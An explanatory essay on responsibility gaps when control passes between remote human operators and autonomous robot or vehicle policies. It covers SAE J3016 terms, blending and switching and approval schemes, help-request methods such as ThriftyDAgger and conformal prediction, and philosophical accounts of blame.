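# Responsibility gaps when control passes between remote humans and autonomous policies

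## What a handoff of control is and how responsibility can go missing

Many machines sold as autonomous, including robotaxis, pavement delivery robots and some surgical and care robots, rely on a remote person to help when they cannot continue alone. Most of the time the machine runs on a policy, which is the part of the system, either programmed or trained on data, that turns what the machine senses into actions. A handoff occurs when control, or the right to decide, passes from the policy to the person or back. Shared autonomy is the broader term for any arrangement in which a person and a policy both influence what a machine does. When a machine harms someone around the time of a handoff, it can be hard to say who should answer for it. Philosophers use the term responsibility gap for cases where a harm seems to call for someone to answer for it but no one meets the usual conditions for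 being responsible. They disagree about whether such gaps exist.

The remote person's share of the work can be very small. In Seoul, Woowa Brothers' delivery robots cover 99.2 percent of their distance without human intervention, according to Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*. The fleet drives a little over 7,000 kilometres a month, so roughly 56 kilometres a month still involve a person. Because the percentage measures distance, it doesn't show how many deliveries include a handoff. A robot that needed help for ten metres of every two-kilometre delivery would still score 99.5 percent. One operator now oversees more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start. Operators used to watch every robot all the time, but the company now calls them in only when a robot needs something, so they haven't seen what led up to the request.

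### One delivery in six moments

In an invented example, a delivery robot crosses a side street and reaches the far kerb, where something flat and dark covers the ramp. The policy classifies it as an obstacle and the robot stops with its wheels in the gutter, which triggers the handoff. The robot then sends a request to a control room across town. An operator who has just finished with another robot opens the camera feed to assess the scene, and sees a flattened cardboard box and empty pavement beyond. She accepts the case by pressing a button, then marks the ramp as passable, and the robot starts to climb. Once it is on the pavement, the ordinary policy resumes and she closes the window, which completes the return of control.

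Just after the video frame she relied on, a man steps backwards onto the ramp. The robot's sensors detect him, but the software lets an operator's mark override whatever they detect inside the marked area, so the robot does not brake. It knocks him over and he breaks his wrist.

The six moments follow, with some merging, a sequence that Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, drew from interviews with nine teleoperation experts. They knew of no earlier publication that set the process out. In the experts' accounts, the vehicle notifies the operator while moving to a safe state, and the operator assesses the scene before taking over. The interviews are thin evidence of what happens in real control rooms, since only nine people filled in a template with five predefined phases, and few of the individual steps came from more than three of them.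 They do show that acceptance can be required from the vehicle as well as the operator. In the version where the operator drives, the vehicle offers several ways of working, she picks one, and the vehicle has to approve it. At the end she requests self-driving, and the vehicle checks its own confidence before resuming. All four experts who worked through the version where the operator only gives advice rated a permanent display of who has control as necessary during the return, presumably because they did not trust operators to know without one.

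### Advice or driving

Authority is the power, by design or by rule, to decide what the machine does next. How much authority the operator took at the kerb depends on what her click did inside the robot. The usual reference is J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). This standard is for road vehicles, but its terms apply to pavements with little adjustment. A central term is the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task.

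SAE International (2021) defines remote assistance as a distant person giving information or advice when the automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage. The ADS still does all of the driving. In remote driving, the distant person does some or all of the driving in real time and has the authority to overrule the ADS on steering and speed. In one of the standard's examples of assistance, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, a remote assistant sees on camera that it is an empty bag, and she instructs the vehicle to proceed. Giving the vehicle a new path around roadworks also counts as assistance.

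*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assistance from driving more sharply, by where the person's input enters the vehicle's processing. Driving software senses, then plans, then acts. Input that the software uses only for sensing or planning is assistance, while input that goes to the controllers or directly to the steering, throttle and brakes is driving. The operator's equipment does not determine which of the two she is doing. She could turn a steering wheel just to show that she would go round an object, and the software could treat the movement as information about the object.

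By this test, the operator at the kerb gave assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that remote staff at most American self-driving companies do the same. Yet her advice also switched off a protection. Shi and colleagues foresee that when an assistant declares an area drivable, the vehicle may disregard an object it had already detected there. They therefore require assistants to monitor any vehicle they send outside the conditions its designers planned for.

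British usage differs. BSI (2023), the United Kingdom's standards body, replaced a definition adapted from J3016 with one under which a person is also driving remotely if she monitors the surroundings so that she can intervene immediately for safety. An operator who does what Shi and colleagues ask of an assistant may therefore be a driver in Britain, and her legal duties may differ even though her work is the same.

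### The fallback state

The robot had stopped before anyone answered its request. A machine that cannot continue needs a safe state that it can enter and hold. J3016 calls this the minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At levels 4 and 5, the standard's two highest levels of automation, the ADS must be able to reach that condition without human help. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium, applies the same idea to remote assistance. When circumstances exceed what the ADS can handle, the vehicle goes to its minimal risk condition and can request guidance. In principle, then, the remote person's role is to keep the trip going, and safety does not depend on her.

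It is less clear how good a stop has to be. J3016 allows anything from halting in the current path of travel to driving back to the depot. According to a critique published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), this makes the definition circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever a given ADS can manage at the time, any system that reliably stops will always reach it and so count as level 4. The proposed fix is to distinguish the attainable condition, which is the best the ADS can do in its present state, from the expected condition, which disregards the ADS's failings. A stop in a live lane satisfies both if a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic. But if a collision with a deer knocks out the sensors, the same stop may be the best attainable and still fall short of the expected condition.

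The kerb robot is more like the vehicle that hit the deer. Cardboard would not have stopped a better robot, so the ADS failed by leaving it in the gutter, in the way of cyclists. If a bicycle had hit it there before any operator had taken control, the inquiry would have started with the robot's makers. The critique concedes that the line between an ADS and the rest of a vehicle is hard to draw. It is unclear, for example, whether a brake actuator is part of the ADS.

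### Four senses of responsibility

"Responsible" can mean several things when we ask who is responsible for the broken wrist. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this in 1968 with a story about a sea captain, retold in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain maintained that winter storms were responsible for the loss of his ship. A criminal court found him responsible for negligence, a civil court found him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. Hart distinguished role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility, where capacity means roughly a sound enough mind. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) lists moral responsibility instead of capacity responsibility, which suits the kerb case better.

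Causal responsibility concerns whose act made a difference to the outcome. Without the operator's click, the robot would have stayed in the gutter. Without the developer's override rule, it would have braked, and without the person who dropped the cardboard, it would never have stopped. Douer and Meyer discuss an earlier measure that gives each agent a score of 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for that agent's act to become decisive. N is zero for the operator, the developer and the litterer, so each scores 1. If two operators had both approved the move and one approval had been enough, each would score 1/2.

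Scores like these do not add up to a fixed total that can be divided up. Douer and Meyer prefer to use information theory to estimate a person's average contribution over many possible events, and they find that it is often low even when the person has major functions. Their model leaves out timing, which is a serious limitation for handoffs because a second can decide the outcome.

Role responsibility concerns whose job it was. Someone who neglects a role still has it. SAE International explains that, under J3016, a driver who stops watching the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver. If the manufacturer had promised the delivery company that pedestrian detection would work at all times, keeping the robot off people's feet would have been the manufacturer's job, regardless of what the operator clicked.

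The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes the question of who deserves blame from causation and from the duties of a role. Suppose a manager at the delivery company had read several reports of near misses with the same marking tool but kept it in service so that lunches would arrive on time. Most people would blame the manager much more readily than the operator.

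Legal responsibility determines who must pay or face punishment. If the city's permit makes its holder liable for injuries, the holder must pay, even if it is an ordering platform that only hires the robots and did nothing wrong.

Besides the operator and her employer, the candidates for responsibility therefore include the manufacturer, the software developer (often a separate firm) and the user, who here only ordered lunch but might have sent the robot to a bad address. Bystanders are candidates too. In a promotional video described in Axios' *Robots learn to ask humans for help* (2026), a Serve Robotics prototype asks a pedestrian to press the button at a crossing. Under J3016, someone who merely creates conditions that the ADS senses is not a remote driver, so a passer-by can help set a robot in motion without having any role in driving it.

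Two crashes in Chicago in March 2026 resemble the invented case. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) describes how a Serve robot crashed through the glass of a bus shelter and, two days later, a Coco Robotics robot hit another. Serve's chief executive attributed the first crash to three sensors failing at once, and the company changed its software to slow the robots near shelters. A Coco vice president attributed the second to dull light, which made the glass hard to detect, and "operator judgment". A remote operator had chosen to go around a post by way of the shelter. Coco retrained its operators.

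The company also paid for the damage, taking "full responsibility for the cost of repair" according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*, and for the cleanup according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1568*. Whether the operator deserved blame depends on what the camera showed, which only the company has described. The vice president's words also don't make clear whether the operator steered the robot or gave it a path, so we can't tell whether this was remote driving or remote assistance.

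### Knowledge and control

*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) explains that philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, each necessary and together sufficient. The person must have had enough control over what she did and known enough about what she was doing. Either condition can fail at any of the six moments.

| Moment | Knowledge fails if | Control fails if |
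|---|---|---|
| Trigger | the policy misreads the scene with full confidence, so nobody hears of it | the developer fixed the threshold for stopping months ago |
| Request | the message reads "obstacle" and omits what else the sensors detect | the request sits in a queue |
| Picture of the scene | the video is late, dark or too narrow | the operator cannot turn the camera |
| Acceptance | operator and software differ on who now has control | the screen offers no way to decline |
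| Action | the operator does not know that her mark overrides pedestrian detection | her stop command arrives after the collision |
| Return of control | she believes the normal protections are back on when they are off | the connection closes while the robot is still on the ramp |

At the kerb, the operator had control only for as long as it took to click, and she lacked the knowledge that mattered. The developer knew exactly how the override worked but was not controlling the robot that day and did not know a man was standing there. The manager knew about the near misses and could have withdrawn the tool, which is why the blame falls on the manager. Without the manager, knowledge and control are split between different people, and nobody has enough of both to be blamed.

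How often that happens depends on how strictly one reads the knowledge condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* treats it as an open question whether blame requires actual awareness or only the capacity for it. Suppose the operator could have seen the man by turning the camera for five seconds. If the capacity is enough, she is to blame and there is no gap. But with twenty other robots on her list, her employer may not have allowed her five seconds, and then what she should have known depends partly on staffing.

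Douer and Meyer describe a harsher version, the responsibility-authority double bind, in which a person has a role without the authority to carry it out. The law may still hold her fully liable for an outcome she could hardly influence. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" from earlier writers to describe her position, in which she takes the blame when the system fails. They observe that designers often create this situation by keeping a human in the loop for unexpected events that she may be unable to handle.

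## How a person and a control policy divide authority

The effect of a person's input depends on how the designers divided authority between the person and the control policy. The operator at the kerb meant her mark only to describe a ramp, but the robot's software treated it as permission to ignore its own sensors. Four arrangements are common. The software can average the person's command with the policy's, let only one of them control the machine at a time, present a plan for the person to approve, or treat the person's input as evidence, which the policy may override.

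### Blending two commands

In a blended system the person and the policy each issue a command at every instant, and software combines the two into the one that reaches the motors. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, treat this as arbitration between the user's input and the robot's prediction of what she intends. The simplest version is a weighted average:

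u = (1 − α)·u_human + α·u_policy

Here α is the policy's share of control, from 0 to 1. At 0 the person drives alone, and at 1 her joystick has no effect. At values in between, the machine follows a command that neither side gave, so nobody has final authority while it is moving. Whoever wrote the rule that sets α comes closest to having it.

That rule usually depends on confidence, since the policy's command helps only if the software has predicted her goal correctly. Suppose she is guiding a robot arm towards a table with a cup and a bowl on it. While the software gives each a probability of 0.5, α might stay at 0. As the arm moves towards the cup and the cup's probability rises to 0.9, α might rise to 0.7. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* proposes this kind of adjustment. Dragan and Srinivasa's user study pointed to other factors, including the robot's confidence in the user and the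 user's individual characteristics. Northwestern University's *Shared Control* project let people, some of them with spinal cord injuries, say aloud how they wanted the sharing rule changed, which gave them some of the authority that designers normally keep.

Designers disagree about how α, which sets the split of control, should change when the person and the policy conflict. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes blending as correcting the person more heavily the further her command departs from the predicted goal. Other systems give her full control when her input fits none of the goals they know. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) presents a system trained to give the person more authority at decision points, such as a choice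 between two paths around an obstacle. Heavy correction suits someone with a shaky hand and a poor joystick. It works badly when she reaches for a light switch that isn't on the list of goals, because the arm will keep pulling towards a listed goal, such as a cup.

### Two safe commands and a collision

Suppose the person is driving a mobile robot towards a pillar. She steers to pass 1 m to the right of it, the policy steers to pass 1 m to the left, and α is 0.5. Counting right as positive, the blend is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, and the robot drives straight into the pillar.

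The blended offset is 1 − 2α, so if the robot must pass at least 0.6 m from the pillar's centre, it crashes for every α between 0.2 and 0.8. A system that raises α smoothly as its confidence grows has to pass through that range. The person cannot easily steer clear either. At α = 0.5, she would have to aim 2.2 m to the right to clear the pillar on her side. Aiming just 0.2 m to the left would also clear it, although the same command would cause a crash if she were driving alone. Whether her steering is safe therefore depends on the policy's command, which she may not be able to see.

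Causal responsibility is hard to assign when a robot hits a pillar because its controller averaged a person's command to go right with a policy's command to go left. On the counterfactual measure that Douer and Meyer discuss, the person scores 1, because the robot would have missed the pillar if she had also gone left. The policy scores 1 for the same reason, and so does the developer who fixed the blending weight α at 0.5, since 0 or 1 would have been safe. An investigator who replayed each command on its own would find nothing wrong with either, because the fault, if there is one, lies in the decision to average them.

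Linear blending averages the person's command with the policy's, so if one steers left around a pillar and the other steers right, the result can be a crash into the pillar. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) reports a proof that linear blending can cause such crashes even when the obstacles are stationary, and adds that it is hard to predict when. Averaging assumes that the person and the policy each have only one possible path, but at the pillar the left and right paths are both good and the one between them is bad.

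His alternative, generalized shared control, builds a joint probability distribution over the future paths of the person, the robot and everything moving around them. It then picks the most probable combination, treating her joystick input as a measurement of the path she has in mind. As a simplified example, suppose the policy gives the left path a probability of 0.55, the right path 0.45 and the middle almost zero. If her input makes it 80 percent likely that she wants to go right, the right path scores 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 and the left 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11. The robot goes right, which is slightly less efficient than the left path the policy would have taken alone.

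Many shared-autonomy systems give no help until they have settled on a single goal, which works well enough when there are few goals. Another method, hindsight optimization, considers all the candidate goals at once. For each possible movement, it estimates the cost of the rest of the task under each goal, weights those costs by how probable the goals are, and chooses the movement with the lowest total. The arm can then start rising over the table's edge before it is clear whether the person wants the cup or the bowl. At the pillar, a collision has a high cost whichever side she had in mind, so the method rejects the straight path, provided the calculation includes her command as well as the policy's. To keep the calculation manageable, the method assumes that her true goal will become known right after the next step, so it never makes a movement just to find out what she wants.

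The performance of both methods depends on the quality of their models. Trautman proves that generalized shared control is optimal for a given joint distribution, but concedes that nobody knows the full distribution in advance. His comparisons with blending are illustrated thought experiments. In the real-world tests he cites, a robot moved through crowds without an operator, and safety and efficiency improved threefold over nearly all other navigation methods.

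### Switching who is in control

In a switching system, only one side's command reaches the motors at a time, so the system doesn't average the two. The difficulty is instead deciding who may switch. Only the operator can switch under human-initiated control, and only the software can under machine-initiated control. Under mixed-initiative control, either can switch, and the most recent switch stands.

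Chiou and colleagues compared ways of dividing control on a small wheeled robot that could either drive itself to a point on a map or follow an operator's joypad. Their switching software compared the robot's speed with that of an ideal planner whose map contained no unexpected obstacles. When the robot's speed stayed more than about 0.07 metres per second below the planner's, the software switched control from the operator to the autonomous system, or from the autonomous system to the operator. They set that threshold by replaying earlier trials and choosing the value that best matched the moments when operators chose to switch. A pilot version switched so often that it was useless. The final version did not switch control while the robot was reversing, on the assumption that whoever was driving was getting out of trouble.

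| Who may switch | Simulated robot, 16 people | Real robot, 12 people |
|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 418.5 s, 10.4 switches | 327.9 s, 9.1 switches |
| Operator or software | 374.2 s, 13.6 switches (1.3 by software) | 349.5 s, 15.1 switches (3.4 by software) |
| Software only | 392.3 s, 3.1 switches | not tested |
| Nobody, operator drives throughout | not tested | 366.3 s |

In the simulation, people finished faster and reported less workload with mixed initiative than when they did all the switching themselves. One participant said that even if he neglected the robot, "at least it will do something meaningful". But practice may account for some of the gain, because the operator-only figures came from the same people seven months earlier.

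The advantage disappeared with the real robot. Participants searched part of a university building for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood in for victims. They were significantly faster when only they could switch modes than when they drove throughout, while mixed initiative was not distinguishable from either. Chiou and colleagues blame what they call a conflict for control. An operator would drive up to a sign to read it, the software would detect that the robot was no longer heading for its waypoint and switch to autonomous driving, and the operator would switch back. A pause of a couple of seconds after each switch didn't stop this. Trials in which the software switched more often also took longer, although it may have switched more often because the operators were already struggling. Many participants said they generally trusted the software but felt it kept them from driving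 freely.

If the robot had hit something during one of these exchanges, a log of the last switch would have shown who was driving but not who was at fault, because an operator who regains control a second before impact takes over at the robot's existing speed and direction. Chiou and colleagues suggest letting the operator and the policy negotiate, so that an operator could refuse to give up control in the middle of a manoeuvre.

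Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* that the familiar principle of giving the human final authority is correct only in some contexts, although always following it would also avoid the conflict. The clearest exception is an emergency that unfolds faster than a person can react.

### Takeovers as a game

Banik and Hovakimyan (2025), in *Flip Co-op*, try to derive when control should switch instead of tuning the timing by trial and error. They model switching as a game in which the person and the machine share the goal of keeping total cost low. At each step, each player either stays idle or acts. While the person is in control, the machine gets control only if both act, so it can never take over alone. While the machine is in control, the person is certain to get control if both act, but if she acts alone she succeeds only with probability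 p. Banik and Hovakimyan use p to represent uncertainty about what she intends, and suspect that it reflects a mismatch between her aims and the machine's. They describe the rules as giving the person higher authority, which is true when she already has control. With p at 0.7, though, a person trying to take over alone fails three times in ten, so she lacks a reliable override.

Each step has a running cost that depends on the machine's situation and on who is in control. Acting adds a cost of h for the person and a for the machine. Let D be the expected future cost of leaving the machine in control minus the expected future cost under the person. If the person tries to take over alone, she succeeds with probability p, so the attempt reduces the expected future cost by p·D and is worthwhile once D reaches h/p. If the machine also requests the takeover, success is certain, and the request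 is worthwhile once D exceeds a/(1 − p).

*Flip Co-op* gives a numerical example with weights of h = 0.35 for the person's cost and a = 0.2 for the machine's. If we treat these weights as plain costs and set p = 0.7, both players should stay idle while D is below 0.5. The person should act alone when D is between 0.5 and about 0.67, and both should act when it is higher. If p were only 0.35, acting alone would not be worthwhile until D reached 1. In the other direction, the person should hand control to the machine only when the machine's advantage is at least h + a, or 0.55.

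Whoever has control should therefore keep it when the other would do only somewhat better, because switching would lose more than it gains. A crash could then happen even though the person and the policy both followed the best available rule, and it would be odd to blame the person for not taking over. It would make more sense to blame the developer who estimated h and a, if the estimates were careless.

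The model has not yet been tested with a real operator. Banik and Hovakimyan tested it on a simulated vehicle following a straight road, a left-hand bend and another straight. In one scenario the machine took over for the bend, and in another the person kept control for most of the route. These results follow from costs and probabilities that they chose. The cost of a takeover for a tired person watching several robots would have to be measured, and it is probably the hardest number in the model to obtain.

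### Approving a plan

Under approval, the policy proposes a complete plan, the person accepts or rejects it, and the policy carries out the plan if she accepts. At the pillar, if the policy proposed going left and she preferred right, she would reject the plan and wait for another. Because the policy never averages two plans, it cannot steer between left and right and hit the pillar.

When a remote operator must approve a policy's plan, she has final authority until she answers. Once she approves, she can't intervene unless she also has a stop button, and the plan may be out of date by the time the robot acts on it. What the robot does if she doesn't answer matters just as much. If it waits for approval, she can veto every proposed movement. If it starts after ten seconds without an objection, the developer has made the decision for any operator who was busy elsewhere. She also can only accept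 or refuse what the policy proposes.

*A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that fastens a screw when an operator decides it should, but controls almost every detail of how the fastening is done. The operator, wearing a virtual-reality headset, brings the tool roughly into place and triggers the start. The robot then aligns the screw and turns it.

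An operator who approves a bad plan is a cause of the resulting harm, because rejecting the plan would have prevented it. Whether she deserves blame depends on whether she could have spotted the flaw. Flaws become harder to spot as the policy improves. If 499 of every 500 proposals are sound, an operator who approves them all without checking will rarely be wrong, so her experience will give her little reason to start checking. The rule for when the policy must get approval also matters, because it determines how many sound plans she sees for each bad one.

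### Advice that the policy may reject

When the person's role is advisory, the policy treats their input as one more piece of information and makes the final decision. Trautman's method treats operators this way whenever their input conflicts sharply with all the other information. He imagines a driver who has been reading, looks up, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. A system that switches control when the driver touches the wheel would give control to this startled driver. Generalized shared control assigns zero probability to any path into oncoming traffic, so the jerk has no effect and the car continues on its course.

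A simpler safeguard would average the commands but ignore any unsafe human input. Trautman gives a counterexample in which the operator knows more than the robot. A crowd is waiting for a lift, and the operator hears it coming. She tells the robot to go straight ahead because the people are about to move. The safeguard rejects her command because the way is still blocked, and the robot edges along the wall and gets caught among the people boarding. Generalized shared control keeps a low-probability path through the crowd, and her command is enough to make it the preferred one.

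The software at the kerb could not reject the operator's mark. If the mark had been advice in the sense used here, the detection of the man on the ramp would have outweighed it and the robot would have braked. But the same design might have left the robot in the gutter, because if the policy had assigned a very high probability to the cardboard being an obstacle, it would have rejected her correction too. People give advice mostly when the policy is wrong, so a policy that discounts whatever contradicts its own perception will discount the most useful advice. Better perception eases the problem, but until it improves, designers have to choose between risking that the robot follows a wrong instruction and risking that it rejects a right one.

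### Machines that combine arrangements

Real machines combine these arrangements and need a ranking for when they conflict. The robot built by Chen and colleagues blends the operator's commands with its own, using weights fixed in advance for each stage of the task. Three layers take priority over the blend. The first is an emergency stop that halts everything. The second is a set of limits on force, speed and workspace, which apply to the human's commands as well as the robot's. The third is the operator's override. When she squeezes the grip button, her command replaces the blend entirely, which rules out the pillar problem, but the software can still clip or refuse it. An operator who has been told she has an "override" might reasonably expect it to rank higher.

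Chen and colleagues tested the robot in a laboratory mock-up, where ten novices operated it in the modes that involve a person. Autonomous operation did best when everything was well calibrated, but shared control coped better with disturbances too large for the automatic routine to correct.

Chen and colleagues also score how much of a task the human controls. In shared drilling, the person brings the drill near the mark and the robot aligns it and drills, so the person performs one of the three subtasks and the score is 0.33. Chen and colleagues warn that quite different divisions of work can produce the same score. Someone who only positioned the drill and someone who only pressed the start button would both get 0.33, but if the drill went through a live cable, they would be responsible for very different things.

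### Responsibility, authority and ability

Human-factors researchers have proposed a consistency rule for arrangements like these:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

It is unfair to hold a person responsible for more control than she had the authority to exercise, and unwise to give her authority over more than she is able to handle. Ability includes time, tools and staff as well as skill. Authority covers both controlling the machine and changing who controls it. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, connects these concepts to accountability and to meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to relevant human reasons and that its actions be traceable to a person who understands it.

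| Arrangement | The person's authority | Ability she needs | Responsibility is excessive if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blending | a share of every command | knowledge of α and of the policy's command | she answers for the whole movement |
| Switching | full control during her turn | readiness at the moment control arrives | she answers for a situation she inherited too late to change |
| Approval | yes or no | time and a view good enough to expose a bad plan | she answers for a flaw that the view did not show |
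| Rejectable advice | none over the movement | an accurate picture of the scene | she answers for what the policy did with sound advice |

Blending does worst because, at α = 0.5, the person would have to know to aim 3 m to the right of the pillar to make the robot pass 1 m to the right of it. Human-initiated switching does best in theory, because the same person has the controls and decides when to give them up.

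The power to take over control can itself create responsibility. An airline captain may take control from the co-pilot at any time, and if a less experienced co-pilot causes an accident, the captain usually has to answer for it too. By the same reasoning, an operator who can take over a robot whenever she likes is partly responsible for leaving the policy in control. The comparison is limited, because the captain sits in the cockpit and watches one aircraft, while an operator with twenty robots has the same authority but not the ability to use it. Under the rule, her employer should either reduce the number of robots or expect less of her.

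The rule limits how much responsibility the operator should bear but doesn't determine who should bear the rest. Software cannot be held accountable, so a policy with 80 percent of the control cannot bear 80 percent of the responsibility. The obvious candidates are the people who develop and test the machine, since they fixed the division of authority before the machine moved. But the rule applies to them as well, and they cannot foresee every encounter. If nobody could have foreseen or prevented a harm, a strict reading of the rule leaves part of the responsibility with nobody. The pillar case is different, because anyone who has chosen to average commands since 2016 could have looked up what might go wrong.

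## How a machine asks for help and what a remote person can do in time

In some systems, a handoff starts when a person watching the machine sees something she dislikes and steps in. In others, the software requests help when its own measure of uncertainty or risk passes a threshold. Requests let her do other work instead of watching constantly, but the software has to detect when it needs help, and the machine has to wait until she answers.

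### The person decides

In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a human driver decides when to take control from a policy in training. She takes over by turning the wheel, keeps control as long as she likes and presses a button to give it back. An older training method, DAgger, made a weighted random choice at every time step between the driver's command and the half-trained policy's. Drivers could experience this as lag in the controls, which probably made their driving a worse example to learn from. On a task that involved weaving between stationary cars on a two-lane road, the policy learned faster and more steadily with HG-DAgger than with DAgger, measured by collisions and departures from the road. Kelly and colleagues concede that the method does not suit settings where the human cannot quickly recognise danger and react, and a control room across town may well be such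 a setting.

They also derived a warning threshold from the driver's behaviour. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and the software logged how much they disagreed each time the driver took over. The threshold was the average of the last quarter of those readings, and above it the policy was probably unreliable. A driver who lets trouble develop before taking over would probably produce a higher threshold than a nervous one, so the threshold could still reflect her habits after her shift ends.

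### The software decides

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, had the software call the person, within a budget fixed in advance. It works as follows.

1. A person demonstrates the task, and the software trains several versions of the policy on different samples of her demonstrations.
2. At each time step the software measures novelty, which is how much the versions disagree about the next action.
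3. It also estimates risk, which is 1 minus the estimated chance that the policy will reach the goal from here.
4. If either number passes its threshold, the software calls her and she takes control.
5. She keeps control until the policy's choices are close to hers and the risk has fallen below a second, stricter threshold.
6. After each attempt, the software retrains the policy on what she did while in control.

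With a budget of 1 percent, the software calls the operator when novelty or risk is higher than in 99 percent of the states the policy has visited. It returns control to the policy only when risk is below the median. The gap between the two thresholds helps prevent the rapid switching that troubled the operators studied by Chiou and colleagues.

In a simulation of threading a ring over a peg, the trained policy succeeded alone in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger's policy and 24 for one trained only on demonstrations. When the policy could ask for help, it succeeded in all 20 trials. On a real surgical robot routing a cable around four pegs, it succeeded alone in 12 of 15 trials, compared with 10 for HG-DAgger, a difference too small to mean much.

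Whether ThriftyDAgger saves the person work depends on how much time each interruption takes. In training on the peg task, she took over 0.88 times and performed 43.6 actions per successful attempt with ThriftyDAgger, against 1.49 times and 20.3 actions with HG-DAgger. If each switch takes her L time steps, the totals are 0.88L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger and 1.49L + 20.3 for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger takes less of her time only when L is above about 38 steps, in a task that lasts at most 175.

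The budget also ties the threshold to staffing. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could be lower at night, when fewer operators are available. The same robot at the same kerb might then call for help at noon but carry on alone at midnight, even though the kerb is no safer. If the robot hurt someone at night, investigators should ask who set the night budget.

### Asking when several answers are plausible

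It is not obvious how often a robot will fail at a given risk threshold. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one. A language model proposes four next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. The robot carries out the option if the resulting set contains only one, and a person chooses if it contains more.

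To decide what goes into the set, developers collect examples with known right answers, say 400. They score each one as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer. For the set to include the right answer 85 percent of the time, the basic version of the method uses the 341st lowest score as the cutoff. If that score is 0.8, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.2. Suppose a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and assigns 0.6 to the plastic bowl and 0.3 to the metal one. Both are in the set, so it asks for help. If it assigned 0.9 to the plastic bowl, only that option would be in the set, and it would go ahead.

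In a test with a real arm sorting toy food, the robot chose correct plans in 76 percent of trials, close to its target of 75 percent. Without help, it did so in 41 percent. It needed a person at 58 percent of steps and in 92 percent of trials, but many of its questions were reasonable because Ren and colleagues had deliberately withheld some of the person's preferences. With a simpler way of building the set, the robot chose correct plans equally often but asked for help at 72 percent of steps.

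The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the calibration examples, the robot perceives the objects correctly and can carry out the chosen step, and the person answers correctly. Even then, it is an average across tasks, so with an 85 percent target, up to 15 percent of tasks can fail. In some of those failures, the set holds a single wrong option, so the robot does not ask for help.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, distinguished two reasons for a robot to ask for help. It asks the user a question in words when several of its possible actions fit the instruction, and asks her to take over when none does. In a block-insertion task on a real arm, people intervened in 5 percent of time steps, compared with 6 percent with HG-DAgger and 26 percent with a method that asks whenever its networks disagree. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single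 step because they considered answering easier than steering. That is fair for someone already looking at the robot, but it undercounts the effort for someone who has to open a camera feed first.

Robots increasingly run on models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. For these models, *INSIGHT* (2025) found conformal prediction useful as a baseline but called for methods designed for actions that unfold over time. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor to estimate how far the model's action would differ from an expert's. They chose the predictor's threshold by running whole tasks and counting failures. Their method met its success target in 11 of 12 simulated settings.

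When a robot running one widely used model could ask an expert for help, the expert made 49 percent of the decisions and average success rose from 62.8 to 72.0 percent. Asking equally often but at random moments gave 65.5 percent, so the timing of the requests mattered. On the longest tasks, the expert made two thirds of the decisions and the robot still failed more often than it succeeded. The expert was another trained policy in a simulator, and no remote person could answer requests at that rate.

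### Corrections become training data

In HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger, whatever the person does during a takeover trains the next version of the policy. Companies and laboratories now do this with fleets of robots. In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two people supervise twelve robots. One stood on the floor, watched the robots and triggered the takeovers, and the other took over remotely, so the person who judged a handoff necessary was not the one who received control. The next round of training used both the interventions and useful stretches of the robots' own work. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) combined the two sources in the same way on 16 two-armed robots and reports that a single policy reached an average success rate of 95 percent on eight tasks.

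The evidence suggests that human interventions are not always the best possible actions, although earlier methods typically assume they are, as *ROVE* (2026) points out. In about 40,000 recorded steps of human intervention, *Q-OIL* (2026) found that corrections were worse on average than ordinary demonstrations, and that the fully trained policy came to prefer different actions in the same situations. A person who takes over mid-movement has to start from whatever bad position the policy has left the machine in. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) warns that training a policy to copy imperfect corrections exactly can lead it away from the behaviour people wanted. It proposes treating each correction as evidence about a range of acceptable actions.

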